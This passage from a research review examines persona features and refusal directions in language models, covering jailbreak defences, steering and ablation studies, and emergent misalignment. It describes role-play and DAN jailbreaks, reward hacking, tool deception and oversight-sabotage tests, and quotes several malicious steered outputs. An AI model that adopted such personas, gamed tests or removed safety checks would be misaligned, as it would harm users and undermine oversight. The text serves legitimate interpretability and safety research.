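Suppressing the persona alone had almost no effect on jailbreak success in either model, but it made a large difference when the researchers also amplified refusal. In Falcon-Mamba, suppressing the persona reduced the success rate by 2.0 percentage points, amplifying refusal reduced it by 43.5, and doing both reduced it by 64.0. In Mistral, the reductions were 1.0, 20.0 and 92.0 points. The persona seems to have helped the models keep giving harmful answers even when refusal was amplified. If it had worked only by switching refusal off, suppressing it alone should have brought refusal back.

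When the researchers amplified refusal alone in Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 replies opened with a disclaimer, compared with 13 without the intervention. In 28 replies, the model clearly went on to give the harmful answer.

The result varies with the model and the persona. Against the scheming persona, amplifying refusal alone reduced the jailbreak's success rate on Falcon-Mamba from 98.0% to 11.0%. Against the original role-play on Mistral, using both directions reduced the rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%. In a separate test of that role-play on Mistral, amplifying refusal alone raised the rate from 63.5% to 78.0%. The two-direction method also failed to transfer to RWKV-6 and Zamba2, which have different architectures. The scheming persona succeeded only 1.0% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, so there was little for a defence to improve.

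### The angle between persona and refusal

Part of the variation may come from the angle between the two directions. In Falcon-Mamba they were slightly opposed, with a cosine of −0.30. In Mistral's residual stream, the cosine for the same role-play was +0.74, so the role-play text moved activations towards the refusal direction, even though the jailbreak usually worked.

This could be explained by the fact that r contains the model's recognition of harm as well as refusal. A transgressive persona could make a prompt look more harmful and so raise the activation along r, even though the model still complied. Yeo and colleagues separated harm features from refusal features, but this measurement doesn't, so it can't confirm the explanation. It does show that a high value along the refusal direction doesn't always mean the model will refuse.

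The angle between the refusal direction r and the persona direction p also affects whether researchers can change refusal and persona independently. If r and p are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.74, adding r and then removing the component along p also removes 0.74², or about 55%, of the push towards refusal. With a cosine of −0.11, the loss would be only about 1%. Researchers measured a cosine of −0.11 in Mistral's attention output, before the model adds it to the residual stream. In Llama, the cosine fell from +0.52 in the residual stream to +0.08 in the attention output.

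The successful combination in Mistral used directions from the attention output. With directions from the residual stream, attack success stayed at 100%. The researchers attribute this failure to the angle, which is plausible. But in their other experiments, residual-stream directions also tended to produce broken text, which the judge sometimes counted as a successful attack, so text quality may explain some of the difference.

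The researchers used directions rather than SAE features, so suppressing the persona also removes any effects of the role-play text's length, formatting and instructions. They did not check whether a feature like OpenAI's toxic persona feature (#10) was active.

The experiments make it most likely that in persona jailbreaks, the persona shift happens alongside the weakening of refusal features. Refusal features weaken when jailbreaks succeed, so jailbreaks probably don't simply bypass them. But removing the persona direction didn't restore refusal, which it should have done if the persona alone were suppressing it. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o is another reason to treat persona and refusal as separate, since it became malicious after training on bad advice even though it had no refusal training.

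Llama-3.1-8B would suit a more direct test because Yeo and colleagues have identified refusal features in it, and Arditi and Chen have found an "evil persona" feature. Researchers could reduce the persona feature during a successful jailbreak and measure whether the refusal features recover before the reply starts. If the refusal features recovered, the persona feature would be at least partly responsible for switching refusal off. If the answer became harmless while the refusal features stayed weak, the persona feature would have been contributing to the harmful answer in some other way.

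### Defences that use SAE features

Strengthening refusal features as a defence against jailbreaks can damage a model's other abilities. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes a 2024 attempt by O'Brien and colleagues, who found features that were active when a model refused and steered the model with them. It refused more often, but its scores on a test of general knowledge fell substantially as the steering became stronger.

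The defence in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, called CC-Delta, chooses features by what a jailbreak changes. The researchers put the same harmful request in a prompt by itself and inside a jailbreak, then compared each feature's average strength over the words of the request:

dᵢ = (average zᵢ in the request alone) − (average zᵢ in the same words inside the jailbreak)

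CC-Delta keeps features that shifted consistently across 2,020 pairs of prompts. While the model runs, the method adds each feature's average shift back, moving the feature towards its state without the jailbreak. Four of the five jailbreaks in the training data redefine the speaker as either a wicked character or an assistant in a special mode.

The researchers tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters against thirteen types of attack, eight of which were not in the training data. In 11 of 12 comparisons covering general knowledge, following instructions and fluency, CC-Delta preserved more of the models' abilities for a given improvement in safety than steering with a similar difference in full activations. The two methods tied in the other comparison. CC-Delta also worked better against the unfamiliar attacks. Effective protection often required changing tens to hundreds of features,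 which is consistent with Swain and Dutta's finding that restoring one feature rarely restores refusal.

In Llama, steering also became worse when the researchers dropped either the comparison of matching words or the statistical filter used to select features. Dropping both made the model safe but removed most of its usefulness. Even with the full method, gains in safety came with a roughly proportional loss in instruction following and a much smaller loss in general knowledge. None of these three measures tracks how often a model refuses harmless requests, so those refusals could increase without lowering its scores.

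The features CC-Delta selects in Llama mostly weaken under a jailbreak, perhaps partly because of how it selects them. It compares feature activity only on the words of the request, while a persona feature may be most active on the description of the character. CC-Delta could miss a feature that influences the reply but peaks on that description. So the features that best restore refusal may not be the ones that make a persona jailbreak work.

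*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) proposes suppressing the features that support a harmful answer while also strengthening refusal features. The researchers argue that amplifying refusal alone is too weak when the model already has strong support for a harmful answer. Their method first lets the model begin an answer and uses attribution to find the features that support it. It then restarts the answer with those features set to zero throughout, and strengthens a fixed set of refusal features over the first few tokens. They chose refusal features that were more active in refusals than in either ordinary or harmful answers.

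REINS resembles the experiment with persona and refusal directions, but it suppresses whatever supports the current harmful answer, whether or not it concerns a character. Ding and colleagues report that the combination reduced harmful answers and increased coherent refusals more than earlier SAE methods did. Some of those earlier methods had looked safe when only harmful answers were counted, but only because the model's text had become incoherent.

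Their main test set contains 900 harmful requests hidden in roles, professional pretexts or formatting tasks, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. Without steering, Qwen3.5-4B-Base gave harmful answers to 90.3% of the hidden requests. The researchers had revised the prompts to get more harmful answers from this same model, so the figure does not estimate its usual behaviour. The test models were base models, which lack the refusal training that chat models receive. Success on them shows that SAE steering can produce refusals, but is weaker evidence that it can restore a chat model's refusal features after a jailbreak has weakened them.

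REINS largely preserved performance on two difficult knowledge tests, and an optional gate further reduced side effects by applying the method only to prompts that seem risky. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* shows the benefit of a gate more clearly, although it steers with a direction instead of SAE features. Amplifying refusal on every prompt made Falcon-Mamba refuse 86.0% of harmless requests worded to sound harmful. When a detector controlled when steering was applied, the rate was 12.0%, the same as without any defence.

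The researchers had trained the detector on requests of that kind, and it did less well on a harder set, where the model refused 32.5% of harmless requests without the defence and 46.3% with it. Returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector flagged a prompt stopped just as many attacks and led to almost the same refusal rate on harmless requests, 47.5%. Steering the model's internal activity therefore offered little practical advantage over blocking the prompt. Both defences also depend on a detector that a persona may defeat. In RWKV-6, adding a "Do Anything Now" prompt to harmful requests reduced the share that the detector flagged from 100% to zero.

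## What steering and ablation do to the model's answers

Steering and ablation experiments keep the prompt fixed and change a model's features directly to see whether its answers change, whereas jailbreak experiments change the prompt and record how the features change. Most steering and ablation experiments use harmless questions, so they mainly test whether a feature makes a model give harmful answers unprompted, not whether it makes the model comply with a dangerous request.

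### The size of the push in GPT-4o

In the first round of their search, Wang and colleagues steered with each of the 1,000 candidate features by adding a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. If that vector is at right angles to an activation of typical length, adding it makes the activation about 8% longer and turns it by about 22 degrees.

A steering strength of 0.4 is large for one feature. If 64 equally strong features (the most that the SAE allows at one token) were at right angles to one another and made up an activation of length 100, each would have a length of 12.5. A strength of 0.4 gives one feature a length of 40, about three times as much. This is only a rough guide, because real features vary widely in strength.

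Wang and colleagues chose 0.4 because in their experience it usually changed a model's behaviour without ruining the text. For the final ranking, they used the highest strength for each feature that kept incoherent answers within the 10% limit.

This procedure compares features at different strengths. A feature that garbles the text at a low strength is steered less, so its place on the list depends partly on how strongly it can be steered before that happens. The first round also favours features that work at 0.4, because a feature that needed 0.6 to have any effect would have dropped out before the researchers tried that strength.

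### Turning the toxic persona feature up and down

Adding more of the toxic persona feature (#10) to the original GPT-4o made its answers more malicious, and no other feature on the list had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues plot the changes in percentage points, on a scale that runs to tens of points. Their plot for #10 stops at a strength of 0.45 because they show only strengths that keep incoherence within the limit.

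The steered answers are openly malicious. When Wang and colleagues asked the model which historical events it would change, it proposed enslaving and killing far more Native Americans to profit from furs and minerals. When they asked it to design a religion, it made power over others the central belief. Parts of the answer about history barely make sense, and OpenAI notes that answers at these steering strengths are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly. Models fine-tuned on bad advice are mostly fluent, so steering with #10 reproduces their malice better than their fluency.

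The size of the push alone does not explain why GPT-4o became malicious. In the first round, all 1,000 features received a push of the same size, and #10 still stood out from the other candidates. Vetter and colleagues' experiments on smaller open models support this, since randomly chosen features almost never produced misaligned answers, even at the best strength for each.

Wang and colleagues also subtracted #10 from the nine misaligned models, at strengths of up to 0.55. This made the models less malicious. According to OpenAI, it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The insecure-code model had a lower misalignment score to begin with, so there was less to remove. The legal-advice model may also have relied more on other features. Adding back the assistant persona feature (#-1) worked more consistently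 in OpenAI's later experiments, bringing every misaligned model's misalignment score below 1%.

Steering toward or away from feature #10 therefore has a large effect, which is good evidence that the feature can control malicious answers in GPT-4o. But a model could still give malicious answers after being steered strongly away from #10, so the feature is probably not their only cause.

### Different features produce different harms

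The misalignment score does not distinguish between kinds of malicious answers. Wang and colleagues therefore used a broader set of prompts to test whether the ten features cause the same kind of misbehaviour. They measured behaviours such as recommending illegal acts and giving incorrect information separately, and they call the combined results a model's misalignment profile.

Steering with feature #10 led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. Feature #31, for sarcasm and satire in reported speech, could make the model give incorrect facts. Feature #55, for sarcasm in fiction, most strongly influenced how often the answers were satirical or absurd.

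These differences make sense if the features represent different ways of speaking, since a satirist often says false things on purpose and a villain has no particular reason to. The differences also mean that #10's place at the top of the list depends on what the researchers measured. The misalignment score is based on intent to harm, so a wrong answer alone does not count. Wang and colleagues also class satirical and absurd answers as incoherent, which may have limited how strongly they could steer with #55. If the score were based on factual errors, #31 might well have ranked above #10.

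The fine-tuned models also have profiles, and none matches the profile of any single feature. The model trained on insecure code was less likely than the others to give incorrect answers, and more likely to mention privacy violations or a desire for control. Models trained on bad advice more often gave the user harmful advice. Those trained on subtly wrong advice recommended illegal acts less often and gave fewer absurd answers than those trained on obviously wrong advice.

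Each dataset probably strengthens a different mixture of features, rather than just #10, and the mixture shapes the harm. Feature #55 provides some direct support for this, since it was more active in the models trained on obviously bad advice, which also gave more absurd answers. Wang and colleagues trained only one model per dataset for that comparison, and they say their understanding of how the features relate to behaviour is limited.

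A second search, on a different kind of bad behaviour, found other features. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on the tests meant to check them, for example by modifying or skipping a test. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment measure, but it did worse than a model trained on honest answers in three other tests:

- **Tool deception:** whether the model confidently answers questions that need a tool it doesn't have.
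- **Oversight sabotage:** whether it removes a safety check when doing so helps with its task, such as making a program more efficient.
- **Impossible facts:** whether it makes up answers about events after its training data ends.

The researchers steered with the 100 features that were most active on these prompts after the fine-tuning. A "deception" feature, most active on conversations where one character lies to another, produced the second-largest increase in tool deception. A "description of crimes" feature produced the largest increase in oversight sabotage.

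Steering the original GPT-4o with either of these features raised its scores on all three tests. Feature #10 raised the scores for sabotage and impossible facts, but not for tool deception. The impossible-facts result is compatible with the earlier test, in which #10 did not increase factual errors, because a model can be accurate about things it knows and still make up answers about things it can't know. Wang and colleagues call this study preliminary, and it covers only three features, so I wouldn't read much into the exact pattern. It does show that a feature found through malicious answers can affect behaviour that the original score doesn't measure.

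### The provocative feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to find a "provocative" feature. The feature raised misalignment by 53% in one experiment and undesirable validation (endorsing a user's beliefs when the model should not) by 40% in another. GPT-5 graded the answers for misalignment using Wang and colleagues' rubric.

The first figure, 53%, must be in percentage points, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing added the feature to a separate model that showed no misaligned behaviour, and a relative increase of 53% on zero would still be zero. The second probably is too, but this is less certain because they don't give the steered model's original rate of validation. If it is, the feature made about half the answers worse in the first experiment and about two in five worse in the second.

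As a control, the researchers plotted the typical range of effects from steering with random features. Many of the features chosen by attribution had effects outside that range, and the provocative feature had the most extreme effect.

The provocative feature steered the model towards misalignment more than any of the features on Dupre la Tour and Mossing's attribution list whose closest vocabulary tokens were "murdering", "satan" and "immoral". It is surprising that a feature for angry political writing should have more influence than one for a villain. We can't conclude that it is stronger than #10, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't mention #10 and the two studies may have used different steering strengths.

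Angry political writing takes a side, identifies an enemy and demands drastic action, which may be part of the explanation. A model that answers a question about ruling the world in this style could easily recommend violence or repression, even if it isn't playing someone evil. GPT-5 described the steered answers as aggressive and incendiary, often with violent or extreme rhetoric. Under the rubric, suggestions that are merely weird or extreme don't count as evil, so an angry tone alone should not have produced the 53% increase. The answers must also have contained something harmful, unless the grader often ignored its instructions.

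Undesirable validation is harder to explain with a villain persona, since a villain has no obvious reason to tell users they are right. Political writers, however, often address readers who already agree with them. Alternatively, the feature may make the model take any position to an extreme, so that it agrees too strongly with a user's doubtful belief and proposes brutal policies when asked about ruling the world. Researchers could test this with questions where an extreme answer is harmless, such as how good a sandwich is. If the steered model praised the sandwich extravagantly but remained friendly, the feature would have more to do with intensity than with malice.

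A political agitator is also a kind of character, so the result doesn't rule out the persona explanation, but the character need not be a villain. Anyone who monitored a model only for features such as #10 could miss a feature that strongly pushes the model towards harmful answers but whose typical examples are ordinary political commentary.

### Removing ten features from Llama and Qwen

Steering smaller open models also gives varied results. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen show sample answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with individual features turned up. With the "evil persona" feature, when given a free wish, Llama asked for a nuclear meltdown that would kill millions. With a feature for psychological manipulation, it said that as ruler of the world it would control what people watched and isolate anyone who disobeyed.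 A feature for cruelty made Qwen describe enjoying other people's suffering.

Steering with another of the ten Llama features produced nonsense. Asked how to make a quick buck, the steered model suggested folding a paper clip 17 times to open a rift in time. OpenAI's grader would presumably class this as absurd rather than misaligned, yet fine-tuning on bad medical advice had strengthened this feature along with the others. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often steering produces such answers.

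Arditi and Chen then removed the ten chosen features by setting them to zero at a single layer in each of the two models they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They collected 64 answers to each of eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' study, or 512 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for alignment and coherence.

In both models, the rate of misaligned answers fell substantially and the text stayed coherent. Unlike subtracting #10 from GPT-4o, ablating the ten features to zero only removes activity that was already there, so at least some of them probably contributed to the misaligned answers.

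The rate did not fall to zero, and Arditi and Chen accept that the ten features don't capture everything. Several things could explain the rest. The researchers removed the features at only one layer, so later layers could partly rebuild them. They also chose the ten by hand from a list of 200, and the SAE can't represent everything in an activation. Some of the ten, such as the nonsense feature, may have contributed little to malice.

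Arditi and Chen don't describe a control in which they removed ten random features. The stable coherence scores make general damage to the model an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule it out.

### Removing a persona direction from a larger Qwen model

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report a control of this kind in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*. They used a direction in Qwen2.5-32B instead of SAE features. They calculated it like a persona vector, from the model's misaligned and aligned answers, so it includes everything that differs between the two groups.

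For this test, Drake and Eberstadt used a model that had been fine-tuned on bad medical advice and gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of general questions. They asked the same eight questions as Arditi and Chen and collected 800 answers for each condition. Another Qwen model judged the answers. In a check on 678 samples, its verdicts on whether an answer was misaligned matched GPT-4o's 97.8% of the time.

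| What the researchers removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.4% |
| A random direction | About 22% |
| The direction from a model trained on insecure code | No clear reduction |
| The model's own direction, in the most effective group of layers | 9.8% |
| The model's own direction, in all layers | 3.1% |

Removing the model's own direction from the most effective layers cut misaligned answers from about 171 to about 78 out of 800. The difference is far too large to be sampling error, and the random control shows that removing an arbitrary direction isn't enough. But the test used only one fine-tuned model, so another training run might give a larger or smaller drop.

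The 3.1% figure needs more caution because Drake and Eberstadt count an answer as misaligned only if it is also coherent, but divide by all answers. An intervention that garbled the text would lower the rate without making the model better aligned. Removing the direction from every layer did reduce coherence, so part of the additional drop may come from incoherent answers. The 9.8% figure doesn't have this problem, since coherence was about the same as in the comparison conditions.

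### Why another model's direction didn't work

The failed cross-ablation is perhaps the more interesting result. Drake and Eberstadt found that removing the insecure-code model's persona direction did not also help the medical model, though it should have if every misaligned model used the same direction. Their comparison of directions from four kinds of training data (insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports) suggests why.

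An ordinary cosine can overstate how similar such directions are, because a language model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. The researchers therefore also measured cosines after whitening, which rescales the space to even out this variation. Whitening lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The most similar pair after whitening was insecure code and medical advice, at 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from separate training runs on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so random differences between runs don't explain the low values.

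Drake and Eberstadt conclude that Qwen has a group of partly related persona directions rather than one direction that all misaligned models share. This seems to conflict with the GPT-4o results, where subtracting one feature, #10, helped models trained on nine different datasets. It also differs from a 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues in which, according to Wang and colleagues, removing one direction made many different misaligned models more aligned.

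I think the results are less contradictory than they look. Subtracting #10 could reduce malice even in a model that barely uses the feature, whereas ablating it can't. An SAE feature may also pick out a component that several misaligned models share, while a difference between average activations combines that component with whatever is specific to one model. Drake and Eberstadt also had to use different training methods. The insecure-code direction came from models they had trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, whereas the medical model had all its weights updated. The researchers doubt that this explains the weak overlap, because the two most similar directions came from different training methods, and the financial and sports directions had almost nothing in common despite coming from the same method.

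### Transplanting the direction into another model

Ablation tests whether a misaligned model depends on a direction. To test whether the direction can produce misalignment in a model that didn't learn it, Drake and Eberstadt took the insecure-code direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. The second version was never trained on the bad fine-tuning data, so if it became malicious, other effects of that data could not be the cause.

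The table gives the results of the main run. All the added directions had the same length.

| Direction added | Number of answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0.55% |
| Random | 2,000 | 0.90% |
| Sentiment (unrelated to misalignment) | 800 | 0.38% |
| Persona | 2,000 | 3.55% |

Steering with the persona direction produced about 71 misaligned answers out of 2,000, compared with 11 without steering. The misaligned answers were spread across all eight questions. Among coherent answers, the misalignment rate was 4.92% for the persona direction and at most 1.1% for the controls. Stronger steering increased the effect until the text became incoherent.

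Drake and Eberstadt repeated the transplant with directions from three other training runs. The average was 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They report leaving out a fourth run because it had produced only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent ones, too few to calculate a direction. That is reasonable, but it means the average covers only runs in which the training had clearly worked.

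The rate of about 3% is low compared with the results for GPT-4o, but the training itself also had only a small effect in this setting. Drake and Eberstadt used LoRA to train Qwen on insecure code, and on average the chat version gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time and the base version 1.84%. The transplant therefore produced about as much misalignment as the training that the direction came from. The close match is partly due to tuning, because the researchers had chosen a steering strength that worked well.

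The explanation for why the experiment needed a second model is less convincing. Drake and Eberstadt argue that a base model contains the persona direction but needs instruction training to turn it into coherent misaligned answers, because steering the base model along it mostly damages the text. Later in the same paper, they describe a run with recalibrated strengths in which the base model did give misaligned answers, while two instruction-tuned models resisted. Whether a model can express the direction may depend heavily on steering strength. The later run weakens the general claim about base models but doesn't undermine the rates in the table.

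The stronger transplant and ablation results also came from different directions. The medical direction accounted for about half of the misaligned answers in the ablation test, but when Drake and Eberstadt transplanted it into the base model, its effect was modest and clearly exceeded the controls only at the highest strength. The insecure-code direction transplanted better, but removing it from the medical model had no effect. They could not run the ablation on their fully fine-tuned insecure-code model because it gave almost no misaligned answers. The study therefore has good evidence that Qwen relied on one persona direction and that adding another can cause some misalignment, but not strong evidence of both for the same direction.

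## How training makes persona features active

Researchers can make a model malicious by steering a persona feature directly, but in emergent misalignment they only train the model on bad advice about a subject such as car maintenance. Wang and colleagues propose an explanation of how this training strengthens a feature for toxic characters, and researchers have since tested several parts of this explanation.

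### From bad advice to a bad adviser

A model learns characters in pre-training, some of them callous or dishonest. Fine-tuning on bad advice then trains the model on thousands of answers that a good assistant would not give, which adjusts its weights to make those answers more probable.

When a model is trained on bad answers, such as bad advice about cars, it already represents characters who would give them. Strengthening one of these characters makes all the bad answers more probable at once. Because the character would also behave badly on other subjects, the model becomes broadly malicious, although it could have learned a narrow rule to give bad advice only about cars.

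A simplified calculation shows why training would favour this. Suppose the model's answers are a mixture of two characters:

P(answer) = (1 − w) P(answer from the assistant) + w P(answer from a reckless adviser)

In this invented example, w is the weight on the reckless adviser. The assistant gives a particular bad answer with probability 0.001 and a particular good one with probability 0.1. For the adviser, these probabilities are reversed.

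| | Probability at w = 0.01 | Probability at w = 0.5 | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer | 0.002 | 0.05 | −3.2 |
| Good answer | 0.099 | 0.05 | +0.7 |

Training lowers the loss by making the training answers more probable, so training on bad answers raises w and training on good answers lowers it. The strength of a persona feature could play a similar role in a real model, though a real model doesn't store a single number like w.

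There is good evidence that pre-training creates directions for character traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed persona vectors for being evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published versions from throughout its pre-training. The first usable vectors appeared about 0.22% of the way through pre-training, but they may have existed earlier, because the method only works on models that can already write coherent text. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. The paper reports a similar pattern in Apertus-8B. Because the study used persona vectors rather than SAE features, its results don't show when a feature like the toxic persona feature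 (#10) forms.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, provide more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers. In its reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona", or to the jailbreak characters "AntiGPT" and "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"). Models rewarded for correct advice mentioned such characters much less often. Reinforcement learning provides no example answers to copy, so these characters must have come from the model's earlier training.

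### The loss test

Wang and colleagues tested the last step of the explanation directly by steering the original GPT-4o with #10, changing nothing else, and measuring the loss on each fine-tuning dataset. If strengthening the feature helps a model learn to give bad advice, the loss should fall on incorrect answers and rise on correct ones.

The loss fell on every incorrect-advice dataset and rose on almost every correct one. Strengthening #10 is therefore a direct way to reduce the loss when training on bad advice, even if the rest of the model stays the same. Some of the incorrect answers were technical and only subtly wrong, with no obvious malice. A feature for toxic tone alone would be unlikely to make those answers more probable, so the result somewhat supports the persona interpretation.

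Wang and colleagues also used the change in loss to identify bad data, by predicting whether advice was correct or incorrect. They measured accuracy with the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a perfect classifier scores 1. The method scored 0.82 for individual prompts and 0.91 when they averaged over 6,000 prompts. These scores are less impressive than they look, because guessing would score about 0.67 if the test used all the advice datasets. Guessing scores the share of examples that are incorrect, and each domain had two incorrect sets and one correct set.

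The test shows that strengthening feature #10 would help the model fit the data, but not how much of what the model learned in training came from strengthening it. Changes to other features could also lower the loss, perhaps by more.

### Small amounts of bad data

Real training data is more likely to contain a few bad answers than to consist entirely of them, so Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Each mixture had 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure.

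Feature #10 responded much earlier. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples (300 of 6,000) were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. The sarcasm features were less useful for early detection.

Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring features as an early warning. The 5% result supports using them to check data, but it isn't clear that anything was wrong with the model itself. A developer would also need to compare any rise in a feature's activity with the rise in a model trained on clean data, since good data can strengthen such features too.

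The model trained to cheat on coding tests is better evidence that #10 could give an early warning. It also scored 0% for misalignment, but #10 was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. The feature was less active than in the broadly misaligned models. There was a real change in behaviour to detect, because the cheating model did worse on the separate tests of deception and sabotage.

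Learning to cheat may still be harmful even if a model scores 0% on chat questions. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and other researchers at Anthropic found that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a task) led to emergent misalignment under realistic conditions. Standard alignment training then made the model behave safely on chat-like prompts, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions as well as answering questions. OpenAI's score comes from 44 chat prompts, so it could miss this kind of problem.

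MacDiarmid and colleagues also eliminated the misalignment by adding documents, similar to pre-training text, that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. The proposed explanation predicts this result. If a model has learned that cheating on a test is weak evidence about a person's character, training it to cheat should be less likely to make it adopt a bad character.

### Models without refusal training

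Training on bad advice made the helpful-only GPT-4o, which had no refusal training, about as malicious as it made the ordinary version, so bad advice can't cause misalignment simply by weakening refusal training.

Some harmless data also raised the helpful-only model's misalignment score. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written answers or on code that cheated raised it to as much as three times the original 7%, but most of the bad answers were still of kinds the model already gave. Fine-tuning on bad advice produced malicious answers across many subjects, as it did in the ordinary GPT-4o. Two models can therefore have similar misalignment scores for different reasons, so researchers need to check which questions produce the bad answers.

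Refusal training may matter more in reinforcement learning, where the helpful-only models came out worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more here because the model learns from its own answers. A model that rarely gives harmful answers would have fewer chances to be rewarded for them.

### Human-written data

Wang and colleagues got quite different results when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten datasets of answers or code written by people, including functions with real security flaws, wrong solutions to maths problems and ordinary working code. Within 5 to 10 training steps, some models gave answers that the grader marked as malicious, but #10 was not very active.

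These models were also partly incoherent, and their incoherence and misalignment increased together. When Wang and colleagues applied their usual limit on incoherence, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Flawed data produced only slightly more misalignment than good data, and not consistently. One model, trained on harmless Python functions, gave advice that was bizarre but much less malicious than a plan to rob a bank. It told someone with a trespassing neighbour to urinate on the lawn every morning to assert dominance.

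Wang and colleagues think this is probably a separate effect from emergent misalignment. GPT-4o minimally edited four of the datasets, and training on the edited versions produced less incoherence and less misalignment. The original problem may have come partly from training the model to imitate writing unlike its own. If so, the results show that a misalignment score can rise without feature #10, but they don't show that a model can become fluent and consistently malicious without it.

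The flawed human data is harder to explain in terms of personas. If wrong answers point to a bad character, these datasets should also have strengthened #10, but they didn't. One possible reason is that programmers usually create security flaws by accident, so flawed code is weak evidence of bad intentions. GPT-4o, by contrast, had written the synthetic bad advice on request, so its errors were deliberate. Wang and colleagues don't rule out genuine emergent misalignment from human data, especially data that is more clearly malicious.

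### Re-alignment

If training on good answers favours the assistant character, a small amount of good data should reverse the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on either secure code or correct health advice. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

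Feature #10 became less active as the score fell, but it did not return to its original level in the model re-aligned on health advice. By the end of re-alignment, that model was also still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on good answers about an unrelated subject seems to suppress the broadly malicious behavior without fully undoing the effects of the original training.

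Other kinds of misbehaviour also declined, but some had not returned to normal after 180 training steps. The remaining activity in #10 might mean that the model would become malicious again more easily. Researchers could test this by giving it a few more bad examples.

### Persona directions extracted before bad training

Wang and colleagues identified feature #10 using models that were already misaligned. Nadaf avoided relying on such models by extracting his persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before training it on any bad data. These directions separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. He then fine-tuned the model on bad data from a narrow domain while removing the directions from its activations at every step.

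| Condition during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Persona directions removed | 0.0% |

The 27.7% figure comes from 2,100 answers across three training runs. None of the 83 test questions produced a misaligned answer when the persona directions were removed. These directions partly overlap with the one that represents the assistant, so removing them could have prevented misaligned answers by disturbing the assistant character. Nadaf repeated the experiment, removing only the part that doesn't overlap, and again got 0.0% misaligned answers.

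The model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nadaf based this score on the same alignment ratings, so a general rise in alignment would lower it. The intervention may have removed malice in particular, or the ability to write as any bad character. Either would fit the idea that narrow bad advice and broad malice draw on the same character, but the second would make the method a poor defence, because authors and game designers need models that can write villains.

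Nadaf also used the same persona directions to steer the original model, which had no bad training. As he increased the strength, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, with at least 98% of answers coherent. A random direction had no effect. When he removed the persona directions from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only 36%. The persona directions seem to matter more while misalignment is forming than afterwards, though the later removal may have been a weaker intervention.

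In a different version of the training experiment, Nadaf prevented the weights from updating along the persona directions but let the activations vary freely. This barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. Evidently, other weight changes can still activate the persona directions.

The evidence from the start of training is weaker. Nadaf calculated whether the first weight update would favour misaligned answers to unrelated questions. On 69% of the question groups, insecure code favoured them more than the same code presented as teaching material, as the persona explanation predicts. But ordinary chat data favoured them more than insecure code. After full training, models trained on the teaching version gave more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than those trained on plain insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%), the opposite of what Betley and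 colleagues found in GPT-4o.

If a model infers a character from its training data, the same amount of bad advice should be stronger evidence of a bad character when it covers several subjects. When Nadaf tested this, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects gave 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with an average of 15.4% for one subject, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability of misaligned answers, showed a small effect in the predicted direction. The effect reversed when the measure also accounted for changes in aligned answers, so the test doesn't settle the question.

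Nadaf studied one model and extracted the directions after its chat training, so his results show that the directions existed before the bad fine-tuning, but not that pre-training created them. The OLMo-3 results make a pre-training origin more likely but don't show it for Nadaf's model.

### Web documents about villains

Vetter and colleagues matched web pages to 23 misalignment-inducing features. Besides the stories of villains and domination, the top pages were mostly blogs, opinion pieces and fan sites describing fictional characters. The makers of the four models have not published their pre-training data, so these pages only show the sort of text that may have shaped the features.

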